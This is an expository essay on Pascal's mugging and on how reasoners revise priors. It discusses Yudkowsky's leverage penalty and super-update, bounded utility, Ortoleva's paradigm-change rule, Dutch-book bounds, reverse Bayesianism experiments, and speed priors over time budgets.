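Evidence can overcome the penalty when the stakes are smaller. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies within our reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that the hundred billion or so humans who have lived so far largely determine whether this happens. He puts the prior probability of being one of them at around 10^−68. Overcoming that takes only about 226 bits of evidence, which a person can get by looking around a room. If things are as they appear, only about 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries of life contain experiences like those of a person on Earth today. Simulations of our era would make these experiences more common, but would also reduce the average influence of those who have them. People can therefore accept the penalty and still believe that they matter, as long as their experiences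 are about as rare as their influence.

That requirement can be too easy to meet. One commenter imagined a world where computers of unlimited power simulate any number of happy people, all of whom see a floating sign saying they are in a simulation. If there are a googolplex of them, someone outside the simulations starts with a prior probability of about one in a googolplex that they are outside. But the absence of a sign is about a googolplex times as probable for an outsider as for a randomly chosen inhabitant of that world. Seeing no sign therefore cancels the whole penalty, and the enormous stakes are no longer discounted. Yudkowsky conceded that this "does sound like a problem".

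Yudkowsky also noticed that the Muggle might still act sensibly. If the torn sky is a billion times as probable when the mugger is honest, the Muggle raises the probability of honesty from 1/N to a billion over N. With N lives at stake, paying five dollars saves an expected billion lives, so the Muggle pays. Its decision depends only on the strength of the evidence, not the size of N. But Yudkowsky found it suspicious to hand over the money while remaining practically certain that it would do no good.

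### Concluding that the prior was wrong

Yudkowsky would react differently to the torn sky. Suppose someone put the odds against a hypothesis at a quadrillion to one, then saw evidence that favoured it by a billion to one. By Bayes' rule, the odds would still be a million to one against. Yudkowsky would instead say, "Guess I was wrong about that quadrillion to one thing". He calls this a super-update, which means asking both whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether the prior was a mistake.

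His defence has four steps:

1. A reasoner with limited computing power does not know everything that its own assumptions imply.
2. The prior it states for a hypothesis is therefore only an estimate of what those assumptions imply, and the estimate may be wrong.
3. Such a reasoner may revise a probability when it learns what its assumptions imply. Suppose it gives a theorem X a probability of 50 per cent, and then sees a lemma Y that is probably true and seems to lead to X. It might now give "X and Y" 90 per cent, more than it gave X alone. This would be incoherent if it had known about the lemma's connection to X all along, but it hadn't.
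4. Strong evidence for something that supposedly had a minute probability is a sign of such an error. A reasoner with well-calibrated priors would almost never see it.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Even an agent committed to M can only find upper bounds on a hypothesis's complexity, and it may later discover a much shorter program. In the third step, though, the reasoner learns from the lemma what it had missed, whereas a hole in the sky gives no hint of where the mistake was or what the prior should have been.

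The fourth step depends on where the prior came from. Yudkowsky says that a well-calibrated agent shouldn't see evidence of 10^10 to 1 for something it gave a probability of 10^−100 until the agent is ten billion days old. This fits the likelihood-ratio test if the agent tests about one such hypothesis a day, because a false hypothesis named in advance has at most one chance in 10^10 of gaining that much evidence. But in a lottery with a quadrillion tickets, a scanner that always recognises the winner but also flags one losing ticket in a billion will flag about a million losers. Anyone whose ticket it flags has billion-to-one evidence of having won, but the correct odds are still a million to one against. They shouldn't conclude that the prior was wrong, because it came from counting the tickets.

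Nobody has counted Matrix Lords, so their prior probability has to be estimated. If a person's estimates of strange hypotheses are badly wrong even one time in a thousand, a bad estimate explains the surprise much better than a billion-to-one coincidence does. The super-update therefore suits priors that rest on fallible judgement.

The leverage penalty is an awkward case for Yudkowsky's defence from limited computation. That defence applies most clearly to mistakes in working out what a principle implies, and dividing by N leaves little room for such mistakes. But the principle itself could be wrong. Hanson's argument for it surely has more than one chance in a googolplex of containing a mistake. A commenter called the penalty a "prior ex machina", because a lifetime of data couldn't justify that much confidence in any view about how people affect one another.

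### Evidence that is only imagined

The mugger can reply that Yudkowsky admits he would take the offer seriously if the sky opened. No sight could favour the offer by more than 10^(10^26) to 1, so by Bayes' rule Yudkowsky must already give it a probability of at least about 10^−(10^26). Multiplying that probability by 3↑↑↑3 lives gives more than enough reason to pay now. Similarly, in the smaller example, someone who would give even odds after billion-to-one evidence should currently put the odds against at a billion to one, not a quadrillion to one.

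Yudkowsky refuses, though he accepts that this is incoherent. He says the mugger has to show him the evidence, not just ask him to imagine it. One reason is that a person can imagine strong evidence for anything, while real evidence singles out only a few hypotheses. If each of a quadrillion mutually exclusive hypotheses rose to one in a billion because someone imagined evidence for it, their probabilities would add up to a million.

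This is a good answer to anyone who treats imagined evidence as evidence. But the mugger can argue more narrowly that what people say they would believe after an observation reveals what they believe now. The lottery shows that the limit on the total also applies to reactions to real evidence. If everyone with a flagged ticket moved to even odds, about a million people would each believe they had an even chance of being the single winner.

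A bounded reasoner has a better defence. It may know that it would reconsider a prior without knowing what it would conclude. It cannot rethink its priors for every hypothesis in advance, so it waits for evidence to show which ones need the effort. That justifies leaving most priors unexamined, but not keeping a particular prior after someone has raised the case and the reasoner has decided how it would respond, because it then has no further thinking to do.

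Yudkowsky has a strong motive for keeping the asymmetry, because without it the agent is vulnerable to the mugging again. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of one in a billion to the sky opening, and knows that if this happened it would give even odds to the mugger's promise to save N lives. The promise then has an expected value today of N/2,000,000,000 lives. If N is 3↑↑↑3, this outweighs everything else, and the agent should spend all its resources looking for Matrix Lords. It can avoid this conclusion only by ignoring what it expects to believe later.

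Another commenter saw a conflict between the agent's present and future beliefs. Before the sky opens, the agent thinks a hallucination or false sensor data is far more probable than a real Matrix Lord, so it expects any future super-update to be a mistake. The commenter asked why an agent that can modify itself wouldn't arrange now to dismiss such sights.

Yudkowsky describes the procedure as "formally a tad underspecified". He doesn't say how small the prior or how strong the evidence must be, or how to choose the new prior. A formal threshold rule would settle how small and how strong, but not whether the revision would then amount to ordinary updating on a prior over priors. He first called the whole problem semi-open, then changed this to "wide-open" after a reader objected that nobody could yet be confident enough in the solution to build it into an AI.

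### Changing the decision rule or the utilities

Several critics think Yudkowsky fixed the wrong part of the theory. One wrote that a utility function should reflect what we want and a probability should reflect how the world might be, so badly behaved utilities are no reason to change a probability.

We could instead ignore very small probabilities, because estimating them accurately takes a lot of computation and nobody could check a figure like one in a googolplex before making a decision. But if the possible gain is unlimited, even an estimate that takes a lot of computation is worth making, and a rough one may be enough to decide on. Rounding the probability down to zero would be worse than the leverage penalty, since no evidence could raise it again. To keep the hypothesis open to evidence, an agent would have to keep it among its beliefs and leave it out of its decisions.

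According to *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, very small probabilities violate an implicit assumption behind expected utility theory, though the cutoff for ignoring them remains a bit arbitrary. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* considered ranking actions by their median outcome. This prevents Pascal's mugging, but the agent would then accept a 49 per cent chance of an unimaginable catastrophe for a 51 per cent chance of a trivial gain.

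Bounded utility is the most developed alternative. A commenter called Sniffnoy argued that it follows from a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the standard justifications for maximising expected utility, because the theorem's axioms permit only bounded utility functions. The other standard theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, allows unbounded utility functions but covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, so it does not justify computing the infinite sums that fail to converge.

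A bound can also produce the behaviour Yudkowsky wanted without a super-update. Suppose no number of lives is worth more than 10^12 times one life, and the mugger's story has a prior probability of 10^−20. Paying is then worth at most a hundred-millionth of a life, so the agent refuses. After billion-to-one evidence, the probability rises to 10^−11 and paying is worth up to ten lives, so the agent hands over the five dollars. The agent can also believe the dark energy equations, because it no longer needs a leverage penalty.

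The bound has to be low enough to stop the mugger, and counting only distinct brain states would not make it low enough. One commenter suggested that 3↑↑↑3 lives would mostly be duplicates, since a brain has only about 10^10 neurons, and that duplicates might add little value. But if each neuron is either on or off, there are still about 10^(3,000,000,000) possible brain states.

A low bound misrepresents the values of anyone who cares as much about the last life as about the first. In his dissertation, the philosopher Nick Beckstead calls agents with a low bound timid, because they refuse tiny risks even for enormous increases in possible gains. He calls agents with no bound reckless, because they prefer minute chances of vast payoffs to near-certain excellent ones. He argues that the only way to avoid both is to rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and so on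 back to A.

A bound on value also does not guarantee that a best policy exists. In an example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, an agent should eventually take a certain action, but waiting one more step is always better. This can happen even if the action is never worth more than 1, such as when taking it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t and never taking it is worth 0.

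Bounding utility also doesn't fix priors that are too small for other reasons. If simulating a world required an ordinary computer to track the quantum state of 10^80 particles, a speed prior could penalize that world by about 10^80 bits more than an imitation that took little computation, whatever the observer valued.

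## A formal rule for replacing a prior

Yudkowsky's super-update doesn't specify how improbable the news must be before an agent abandons its prior, or how the agent should choose the next one. In *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2010; final version 2012), the economist Pietro Ortoleva proposes a rule that settles both points. Ortoleva wanted to describe people, who often overreact to dramatic news. His example is an investor who relies on an economic model and updates by Bayes' rule in normal times. After a financial crisis to which the model had given a tiny probability, the investor may decide that the model was wrong from the start and look for another.

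### Ortoleva's rule

The agent has a list of candidate priors. A prior over priors, ρ, gives each candidate a weight. A threshold ε, with 0 ≤ ε < 1, determines which news counts as unexpected.

1. Before any news, the agent picks the candidate with the highest weight, π1, and uses it alone.
2. When it learns A, it checks the probability that π1 gave to A.
3. If π1(A) is above ε, the agent keeps π1 and updates it by Bayes' rule.
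4. If π1(A) is at or below ε, the agent rejects π1 and goes back to ρ. It multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to A, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It then picks the candidate with the highest new weight and updates that one on A.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and there are two candidates:

| | Weight in ρ | Probability of A | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
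| π1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.15 |
| π2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The agent starts with π1, rejects it on learning A, and adopts π2. But an agent can also reject a prior and then choose it again. If π2 had given A a probability of only 0.05, the product of π2's weight and that probability would be 0.005, and the agent would return to π1, whose new weight would be about 0.64.

A conventional Bayesian with the same ρ would use the weighted average of the two candidates from the start. That average gives A a probability of 0.059, which is above the threshold. Ortoleva's agent finds the news so surprising partly because it had been ignoring π2. Ortoleva thinks this is realistic, because estimating many models takes a lot of effort and people like to treat one simple model as true. Relying on one simple model may even be wise, since complex theories can fit past data too closely and predict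 worse.

The threshold is harder to defend. It applies to the probability of the news rather than to a likelihood ratio, so an irrelevant detail can change which prior the agent uses. Suppose a report has probability 0.08 under π1 and 0.8 under π2. The agent keeps π1, because 0.08 is above 0.05. Now suppose the report also mentions that someone tossed a fair coin and got heads. Both priors give heads probability 0.5, so the report's probabilities fall to 0.04 and 0.4. The agent now rejects π1, compares 0.036 with 0.04, and adopts π2.

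This agent lacks the property that *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) calls homogeneity. An agent with homogeneity responds in the same way to two signals with the same likelihood ratios, even if one is much rarer. The paper also describes agents who violate homogeneity in the opposite direction, by underreacting. Making a signal rarer can only move these agents' preferences back towards those they held before it. An agent that suspects its sources make mistakes has some reason to underreact, because a stranger report is more likely to be a mistake.

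A rule based on likelihood ratios would ignore the coin. *The Disagreement Dividend* (2023) models two co-workers who hold different theories of how their work produces results. Each switches to the other's theory if it makes the results more than c times as probable as their own does, where c is just large enough to keep the chance of abandoning a true theory at or below some small level. The rule needs a definite rival theory for comparison, which each worker has but an investor in a crisis may not.

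### Dynamic coherence

Economists usually derive Bayes' rule from dynamic consistency. For example, an investor who plans to sell if a bank fails should still want to sell once it has failed. Together with standard axioms about preferences, this requirement implies Bayes' rule for all news that had a positive probability, but it doesn't restrict the response to news that had probability zero.

Ortoleva replaces it with an axiom called dynamic coherence, which rules out circular patterns in how an agent reacts to news. For example, a detective with three suspects would become certain that the thief is Bob on learning that it is Ann or Bob, certain that it is Carol on learning that it is Bob or Carol, and certain that it is Ann on learning that it is Carol or Ann. Each reaction might seem harmless alone, but together they form a loop. The axiom covers loops of any length. If learning A1 would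 make the agent certain of A2, learning A2 would make it certain of A3, and so on up to An, which would make it certain of A1, then the agent must have the same preferences after learning A1 as after learning An. The detective violates the axiom by being certain of Bob after the first piece of news and of Ann after the last.

Ortoleva proves that an agent satisfies this axiom and the standard ones exactly when its behaviour fits the rule for some ρ and ε. The threshold ε can be zero exactly when the agent is also dynamically consistent.

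*A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2010) shows that the axiom is weak, so the theorem supports the rule less than it seems to. Suppose an agent rules out a possibility only when the news itself does. It then becomes certain of A2 on learning A1 only if A2 follows logically from A1. In a loop, each item would have to follow from the one before, so all of them would be the same item. The axiom therefore never applies to this agent, and under the theorem the agent can respond to news in almost any way.

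This is because we can build a ρ to match whatever the agent does. For each possible item of news, we list a prior that is already certain of that item and contains the beliefs the agent will adopt on learning it. We give these priors nearly equal weights, slightly higher for less specific news, and set ε just below 1. The rule then picks the intended prior every time. So the axioms give little reason to expect sensible revisions. The rule constrains an agent only if somebody fixes ρ and ε before the news arrives.

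### How a bookmaker can profit

An agent that gives up dynamic consistency exposes itself to a sure loss. In the two-candidate example, suppose that once A is known, π1 gives some further event E a probability of 0.2 and π2 gives it 0.8. A bookmaker who knows this offers three trades, each of which the agent considers fair at the time:

1. Before the news, the bookmaker pays the agent 0.2 for a ticket that pays 1 if E happens. They cancel the trade if A does not happen.
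2. Also before the news, the bookmaker sells the agent a ticket that pays 0.6 if A happens. The price is 0.006, because the agent gives A a probability of 0.01.
3. If A happens, the bookmaker sells the agent a ticket that pays 1 if E happens, for 0.8.

If A happens, the agent has sold a ticket on E for 0.2 and bought an identical one for 0.8, losing 0.6. The second trade returns that 0.6 but cost 0.006. If A does not happen, the agent loses only the 0.006. Either way, it loses 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 per unit staked. The bookmaker could not do this to a Bayesian who averaged the two candidates, because that agent would give E a probability of about 0.71 conditional on A, both before and after learning A.

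Weinstein thinks a small loss of this kind may be worth accepting. Someone may be unsure how biased a coin is but assume that the tosses are independent. If the coin alternates strictly between heads and tails, Bayes' rule will make this person ever more confident that it is fair. To avoid such mistakes, a strict Bayesian must include every conceivable pattern in the prior, as Solomonoff did, and the result is incomputable. Weinstein compares this demand to asking chess players to decide their replies to every possible position before the game starts.

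He proves that the sure loss is at most the initial probability of ever making a non-Bayesian revision times the most the agent can win or lose on the bets it makes afterwards. An agent that gives itself a 5 per cent chance of revising, and never risks more than $100 after a revision, has a sure loss of at most $5. In the example above, the agent stands to lose at most 0.8 on the third trade, so the limit is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, compared with an actual sure loss of 0.006.

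The proof compares expected values under the initial prior. Every bet made before a revision is at least fair under that prior. Only later bets can be unfavorable, and they matter only if a revision occurs. The agent suffers at least the guaranteed loss in every outcome, so that loss cannot exceed the expected loss under any probability distribution. The limit therefore holds even if the initial prior is badly wrong about how often revisions will happen. It does not protect the target of Pascal's mugging, though, because the stakes there can be large enough to outweigh any small probability.

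#### Keeping revisions rare

An agent with a low threshold can still revise its prior often. Suppose an agent with ε = 0.05 believes that a coin is fair and receives the results of five tosses in a single report. Each of the 32 possible reports has a probability of about 0.03, so the agent is certain to reject its prior. Weinstein raises this problem against Ortoleva's notion of consistency. Statisticians know the same problem, since a researcher who runs enough tests will find something significant.

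The weights in ρ can still limit how often the agent switches to a different prior. A rival wins only if its weight times the probability it gives the report is larger than the same product for the first prior. If the first prior has a weight of 0.9, the rivals' products add up to at most 0.1 over all possible reports. Under the first prior, the chance of a report that would make the agent switch is therefore at most 0.1/0.9, or one in nine. With a starting weight of 0.999, it is at most about one in a thousand. This limit doesn't help an agent that fits ρ to its behaviour afterwards, because the construction that can match any behaviour needs nearly equal weights.

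Weinstein has a method for agents that cannot list all their rival theories in advance. When the agent begins to suspect a pattern, it specifies which future observations would make it switch theories, and works out how probable its current theory makes them. It may switch only according to such plans, and the probabilities for all the plans it makes must add up to no more than a fixed limit. For example, someone who notices a coin alternating could plan to abandon "fair coin" if the next ten tosses also alternate. The fair-coin theory gives that outcome a probability of 1/1024, so a limit of 0.05 allows 51 such plans. The agent can keep track of the total as it goes, without knowing what it would have suspected in other circumstances.

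### News of probability zero

If ε is zero, Ortoleva's agent follows Bayes' rule whenever it can, and returns to ρ only after something it had considered impossible. Game theorists need an account of this case, because a player must know how to respond if an opponent makes a move that the player was certain they would not make. Roger Myerson's answer was the conditional probability system. It specifies the agent's beliefs after every possible item of news, including items with probability zero, and requires those beliefs to obey the chain rule. If F is a special case of E, and G is a special case of F, then

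P(G given E) = P(G given F) × P(F given E)

Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021), in *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems*, prove that every such system amounts to a ranked list of priors. The agent goes down the list to the first prior that gives the news a positive probability, and updates that one. They call this ordered surprises, and illustrate it with a coin that has part of its edge worn thin:

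| Rank | Outcomes the prior allows | Weight in ρ |
|---|---|---|
| First | Heads 1/2, tails 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second | Thick part of the edge 7/8, worn part 1/8 | 1/3 |
| Third | Two marked spots, 1/2 each | 1/6 |

If the agent learns only that the coin did not land on a face, the ranked list and Ortoleva's rule both select the second prior. The agent then gives the worn part a probability of 1/8 and the marked spots a probability of 0. Suppose instead the news rules out both the faces and the thick part of the edge. The ranked list still selects the second prior, so the agent becomes certain of the worn part. Ortoleva's rule compares 1/3 × 1/8 for the second prior with 1/6 × 1 for the third and selects the third. An agent using that rule becomes certain of a marked spot, though it would have given the marked spots a probability of 0 after the less specific news.

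Ortoleva's rule can therefore break the chain rule even when the threshold is zero. Dominiak and colleagues show that Ortoleva's rule reproduces any ranked list if the weights in ρ fall steeply enough from each rank to the next. *Inertial Updating* (2023) gives an equivalent description of the rule, in which the agent considers the beliefs compatible with the news and adopts the one closest to its old belief, under some measure of distance.

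### Hypotheses that nobody had considered

In all these models, every prior the agent might adopt is on the list from the start. The investor in a crisis may instead have to invent a new model. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this case, called reverse Bayesianism. When the agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it lowers the probabilities of the old ones but keeps the ratios between them the same. The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility gets. Suppose an agent believes that an urn contains 70 black and 30 white marbles, then sees someone add some red ones. If it gives red a probability of 20 per cent, it should give black 56 per cent and white 24 per cent.

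Philosophers of science have developed a similar idea, open-minded Bayesianism, for scientific theories. The agent's hypotheses include a catch-all, "none of the theories proposed so far", whose predictions are unspecified. When someone proposes a new theory, the agent separates it from the catch-all and leaves the probability ratios among the old theories unchanged.

In one example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She expects 1 per cent of dishes to be infected if the kitchen is careful and 20 per cent if it is not. All five tests are positive, and she then first considers that the test strips may be contaminated. The results favour a careless kitchen over a careful one by 3.2 million to 1, and the possibility of contamination does not change that ratio. But five positives would be certain if the strips were contaminated, whereas their probability is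 0.00032 if the kitchen is careless.

The right conclusion depends on the weight she gives the new idea. Suppose she had considered the two kinds of kitchen equally likely. If she gives contamination a prior probability of one in a thousand, it is now about six times as probable as a careless kitchen. If she gives it one in 100,000, a careless kitchen is still about 16 times as probable as contamination. Preserving the old ratios is a sensible constraint, but it leaves the choice of this prior entirely to her judgement.

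### How people respond to a surprise

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people preserve these ratios. In the first experiment, 344 participants watched 20 draws from an urn with 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190 each, then estimated the probability of each prize. The experimenters then brought out a second urn, showed that it held a new prize worth either 15 or 375 tokens, and emptied its 15 balls into the first. The participants gave new estimates for all three prizes, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers.

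Their estimates for the two old prizes fell by about 8 to 14 percentage points on average, but the ratio between them hardly changed. The true ratio was 0.67, and the average change in each of the four groups was less than 0.04. The change in one group was statistically significant but very small. Individual changes varied a good deal, and only 68 people kept exactly the same ratio. In three groups, about as many people raised it as lowered it. In the fourth, 61 people moved one way and 29 the other.

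Few participants reserved any probability for unknown outcomes. Before the second urn appeared, 327 participants gave two estimates that added up to exactly 100 per cent. The experimenters had warned 193 participants that new kinds of ball might be added, but 182 of them still reserved nothing for a new prize. Even after the surprise, only 44 of the 344 participants reserved any probability for another surprise.

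In the second experiment, 174 participants each made 30 draws from each of four virtual urns. Each urn held 100 marbles in two, three or four colours, and nobody told the participants which colours to expect. After every draw they estimated the share of each colour seen so far, and of "any other possible color". Becker and colleagues ran 11 tests for a change in the ratios when a third or fourth colour appeared, and none was significant after correction for multiple testing. But participants were not good Bayesians about unseen colours, because once a new colour turned up, they gave it and the remaining unseen colours more probability in total than they had given all unseen colours just before. About a third still expected another colour after the last draw.

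In both experiments the old ratios remained correct, so the results can't distinguish a careful reverse Bayesian from somebody who never reconsidered them. Becker (2023), in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, describes a further experiment to separate the two. Its 241 participants drew 40 times from each of three urns, and knew that the contents might change after the 30th draw from the first urn, the 20th from the second and the 10th from the third. About half of them also knew that any new mixture would have five equally common colours. The published article, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), reports that when such a change is possible, people eventually discard their old model for a completely different one. People seem to keep old ratios when they have reason to think the environment hasn't changed, and to start again when they don't.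 Reverse Bayesianism is therefore a fair description of behaviour in stable conditions, but this doesn't show that an agent choosing between universal priors should follow it.

### From finite lists to programs

Ortoleva's main theorem assumes finitely many possible states of the world. This still allows very large sets of states, such as all strings of a million bits. He also proves a version for infinitely many states, in which ρ gives each prior a score between 0 and 1. As before, the agent multiplies each prior's score by the probability it gave the news, and a separate ordering breaks ties. The proof uses the axiom of choice to show that a suitable ordering exists, but it doesn't provide a way to construct one.

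A ranked list of priors doesn't help an agent that puts a universal prior first. Every finite string has some program that prints it, so M and S_Kt give every finite record a positive probability. An agent that starts with either would never observe anything that made it move to the next prior.

Ortoleva's rule does lead to revisions, but its threshold works badly on long records. If the agent applies the threshold to the whole record, every prior that regularly gives both values of the next bit a substantial probability will eventually fail. From then on, the agent chooses the prior with the smallest sum of total loss and −log2 of its weight in ρ. If the agent applies the threshold to each bit separately, "fair coin" passes after any number of heads in a row, because it gives every bit a probability of 1/2.

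The rule also assumes proper probability distributions, but the universal priors are only semimeasures. Suppose ρ gives S_Kt a weight of 0.9 and M a weight of 0.1, with ε at 0.05. Since printing n bits takes at least n steps, S_Kt gives an n-bit string at most 1/n of the probability that M does. After 20 bits, S_Kt has given the record a probability of at most 0.05, so the agent rejects S_Kt. The product of ρ's weight and the record's probability is then at least twice as large for M as for S_Kt, so the agent adopts M. This happens whatever the 20 bits are, even if the fastest possible program produced them. For the comparison to be meaningful, the agent must first normalise both priors by rescaling the probabilities of the two possible next bits to add up to 1 at every step.

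Even then, no agent can complete the comparison, because M is incomputable. Finding a short program that prints the record may justify a switch to M, since normalising M can only raise the record's probability. But if the agent finds no such program, it cannot in general conclude that it should keep its present prior.

Weinstein's result carries over more easily. Suppose an agent has a computable prior and switches to a rival only if the rival is 1,000 bits ahead after a penalty for the length of its description. Those penalties make all the rivals together equivalent to a single one named in advance, so the agent's own prior assigns a probability of at most 2^−1000 to ever switching. The largest sure loss a bookmaker could impose is therefore at most 2^−1000 times the largest amount the agent would risk after the switch. For any ordinary stake, avoiding sure losses is practically no reason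 to keep a prior that has fallen so far behind.

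## Whether a rule for revising priors is itself a prior

An agent that switches to a rival theory once the rival is 1,000 bits ahead needs a weight for every rival. With those weights it could average all its candidates from the start and never switch at all. This leads to a dilemma for any rule that replaces priors:

- If the agent reweights its candidate priors by Bayes' rule, it is only updating one larger prior, their weighted average. That average was its real prior all along.
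- If it revises in some other way, its beliefs after some piece of news differ from the beliefs it had held conditional on that news. It is then dynamically inconsistent, and a bookmaker who knows the rule can make it lose for certain.

### How a set of priors becomes one prior

Call the candidates P_1, P_2 and so on, and let ρ(i) be the weight of P_i. Their average is

P(x) = Σ ρ(i) × P_i(x)

The claim is that reweighting the candidates after observing x gives the same forecasts as conditioning P on x.

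1. Bayes' rule changes the weight of candidate i to ρ(i) × P_i(x) / P(x).
2. Candidate i gives a continuation y the probability P_i(xy) / P_i(x).
3. The agent's forecast for y multiplies these two quantities for each candidate and adds up the results. P_i(x) cancels, leaving Σ ρ(i) × P_i(xy) / P(x), which is P(xy) / P(x).

Suppose an agent gives "fair coin" a weight of 3/4 and "always heads" a weight of 1/4. After two heads the weights are 3/7 and 4/7, so the probability of a third head is 3/7 × 1/2 + 4/7 = 11/14. The average of the two hypotheses under the original weights gives two heads a probability of 14/32 and three heads 11/32, and the ratio is again 11/14. The agent has only conditioned on what it saw, though an observer might describe it as having abandoned "fair coin" for "always heads".

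Ortoleva's agent also applies Bayes' rule to its candidates after a surprise. It is still inconsistent, because before the surprise it bets on one candidate alone. To be consistent, it would have to bet on the average of the candidates from the beginning, which would make the threshold unnecessary.

### A prior over time budgets

The dilemma has a direct application to speed priors. Let M_T be the Solomonoff prior restricted to T steps:

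M_T(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, the sum running over all minimal programs p that print x within T steps

Unlike M, M_T is computable. A program cannot read more than T bits in T steps, so there are at most 2^T beginnings of the input tape to try. (For T = 100 that is more than 10^30, so the example is only theoretical.) Suppose an agent starts with a modest T and doubles it whenever M_T assigns the data too low a probability. The agent seems to be replacing its prior with one that allows for slower worlds.

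Now take a Bayesian who is unsure which budget is right, gives the budget of 2^k steps a weight of 2^−k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and averages. A program that needs t steps counts under every budget of at least t. If 2^j is the smallest of those budgets, their weights add up to

2^−j + 2^−(j+1) + 2^−(j+2) + … = 2 × 2^−j

which lies between 1/t and 2/t. The program's total weight is therefore between 2^−|p|/t and twice that. Adding up over all programs, the average lies between S_Kt(x) and 2 × S_Kt(x). For example, a 10-bit program that takes 1,000 steps first counts under the budget of 1,024. The average gives it 2^−19, and S_Kt gives it about half as much.

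So S_Kt is, up to a factor of 2, a meta-prior over time budgets. S_Fast has a similar structure because it averages over the phases of FAST, weighting phase i by 2^−i. Filan and colleagues show that the same phases also produce S_Kt, up to a constant factor, if each program p that succeeds in a phase counts as 1 instead of 2^−|p|.

Different weights on the budgets give different penalties on time. If the budget of 2^k steps has weight 1/(k(k+1)), the budgets from 2^j upwards have a total weight of 1/j, so the penalty on a program that takes t steps is only about 1/log2 t. Any penalty that shrinks towards zero as t grows can be read as the probability that the budget is at least t. Someone who finds S_Kt too harsh on slow worlds and proposes a gentler penalty is therefore proposing different weights for the budgets.

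### Where the doubling rule differs from the average

The doubling agent uses one budget at a time, and this makes a large difference to its forecasts. Consider just two hypotheses. One is a fair coin, with a weight of 2^−5. The other is a 20-bit program that computes for 2^30 steps, about a billion, and then prints a sequence that looks random. Suppose the data match that sequence, and ignore the few steps that coin tossing takes. These are the odds for the slow program against the coin:

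| Bits seen | Average over budgets (S_Kt) | Single budget below 2^30 | Single budget of 2^30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 to 2^30 | zero | 1 to 1 |
| 30 | 1 to 2^15 | zero | 2^15 to 1 |
| 45 | 1 to 1 | zero | 2^30 to 1 |
| 60 | 2^15 to 1 | zero | 2^45 to 1 |

Suppose the agent starts with a budget of 2^20 steps and doubles it whenever the data's probability is at or below 2^−35. The probability reaches that threshold after 30 bits. The first nine doublings change nothing, and the tenth admits the slow program with its full weight of 2^−20. The agent's odds then jump from zero to about 33,000 to 1 in favour, while the average still puts them at 33,000 to 1 against. The agent is more dogmatic than the average while its budget is too small, and it no longer penalizes the program for being slow once the budget is large enough.

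The trigger has the same fault as Ortoleva's threshold. If the bits really come from a coin, they become just as improbable, and the agent keeps doubling its budget forever to no effect. A likelihood ratio between budgets T and 2T would be a better trigger, but calculating it requires computing M_2T(x), which already uses the extra time. The agent must also raise its budget eventually even if nothing surprising happens, because printing a bit takes at least one step, so M_T gives probability zero to every string longer than T.

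Choosing a single candidate is known to worsen prediction. One version of this approach, the minimum description length (MDL) method, uses whichever model has the highest product of its weight and the probability it assigns to the data. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, prove that these forecasts converge to the true probabilities if the true model is on the list, but with error bounds exponentially worse than those for the weighted average of all the models. If the true model has weight w, *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* gives a bound of order 1/w for MDL, compared with ln(1/w) for the average. For w = 2^−30, these are about a billion and about 21.

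A small example shows why the gap arises. Suppose the nth of 999 hypotheses predicts that the first 1 will appear at step n, and a 1,000th predicts 0s forever. Their weights are nearly equal but fall slightly down the list. If the truth is 0s forever, an agent that always trusts the hypothesis with the most weight wrongly predicts a 1 at each of the first 999 steps, because each error eliminates only one hypothesis. The weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions loses only about 10 bits in total, because the probability it gives to a 1 at each step is just one hypothesis's share of the remaining weight.

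### The prior that any forecasting rule implies

The doubling agent's next-bit forecasts still come from *some* prior, even though the agent does not condition on the average over budgets. For any rule that gives probabilities for the next bit after every possible history, let D(x) be the product of the probabilities it gives to the successive bits of x. The forecasts for the two possible next bits add up to 1, so D is a proper probability distribution. When the rule is the agent's, conditioning D on the past reproduces all of the agent's next-bit forecasts.

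The inconsistency is in what the agent believes about more distant bits. In the example above, with only the two hypotheses, its first prior gives the slow program's first 60 bits a probability of 2^−60. D gives them about 2^−30, because after the 30th bit the agent predicts the rest almost with certainty. A bookmaker can exploit this roughly billionfold gap. The agent can close it by quoting D whenever someone asks about distant bits, without changing any of its next-bit forecasts. It is then an ordinary Bayesian with the prior D, and doubling the budget is just part of how it calculates D.

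This seems to me the most important point in the dilemma's favour, since it covers revisions that don't use Bayes' rule at all. It also limits every computable rule for revising priors. If a program carries out the rule and always reaches an answer, then D is computable, and Putnam's argument gives a computable sequence on which the agent is wrong at every step.

### Whether the regress ends

An agent that needs weights for its priors does not also need weights for the possible sets of weights, or any levels above those, because the extra levels collapse in the same way as the first. Let σ(j) be the weight of the jth set, and ρ_j(i) the weight that set gives to candidate i. Candidate i then has a total weight of Σ σ(j) × ρ_j(i), which is a single number, so one level of weights can replace two.

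For universal priors, this means that adding levels produces no new class of priors. Wood and colleagues showed that a universal mixture is always the Solomonoff prior of some machine, provided that a program can approximate the weights from below. An agent that uses a hundred such levels therefore ends up with the prior of a single reference machine, which it could have chosen at the start.

Adding a level does change the constants. Suppose one set of weights gives a machine 1/2 and another gives it 2^−40. Averaging the two sets equally gives it just over 1/4, which is one bit worse than the first set and 38 bits better than the second. An extra level can therefore protect against a bad choice of weights with only a small penalty. But the penalties can add up over several levels. If the only route to a good machine has a weight of 2^−10 at each of five levels, the agent's loss bound grows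 by 50 bits.

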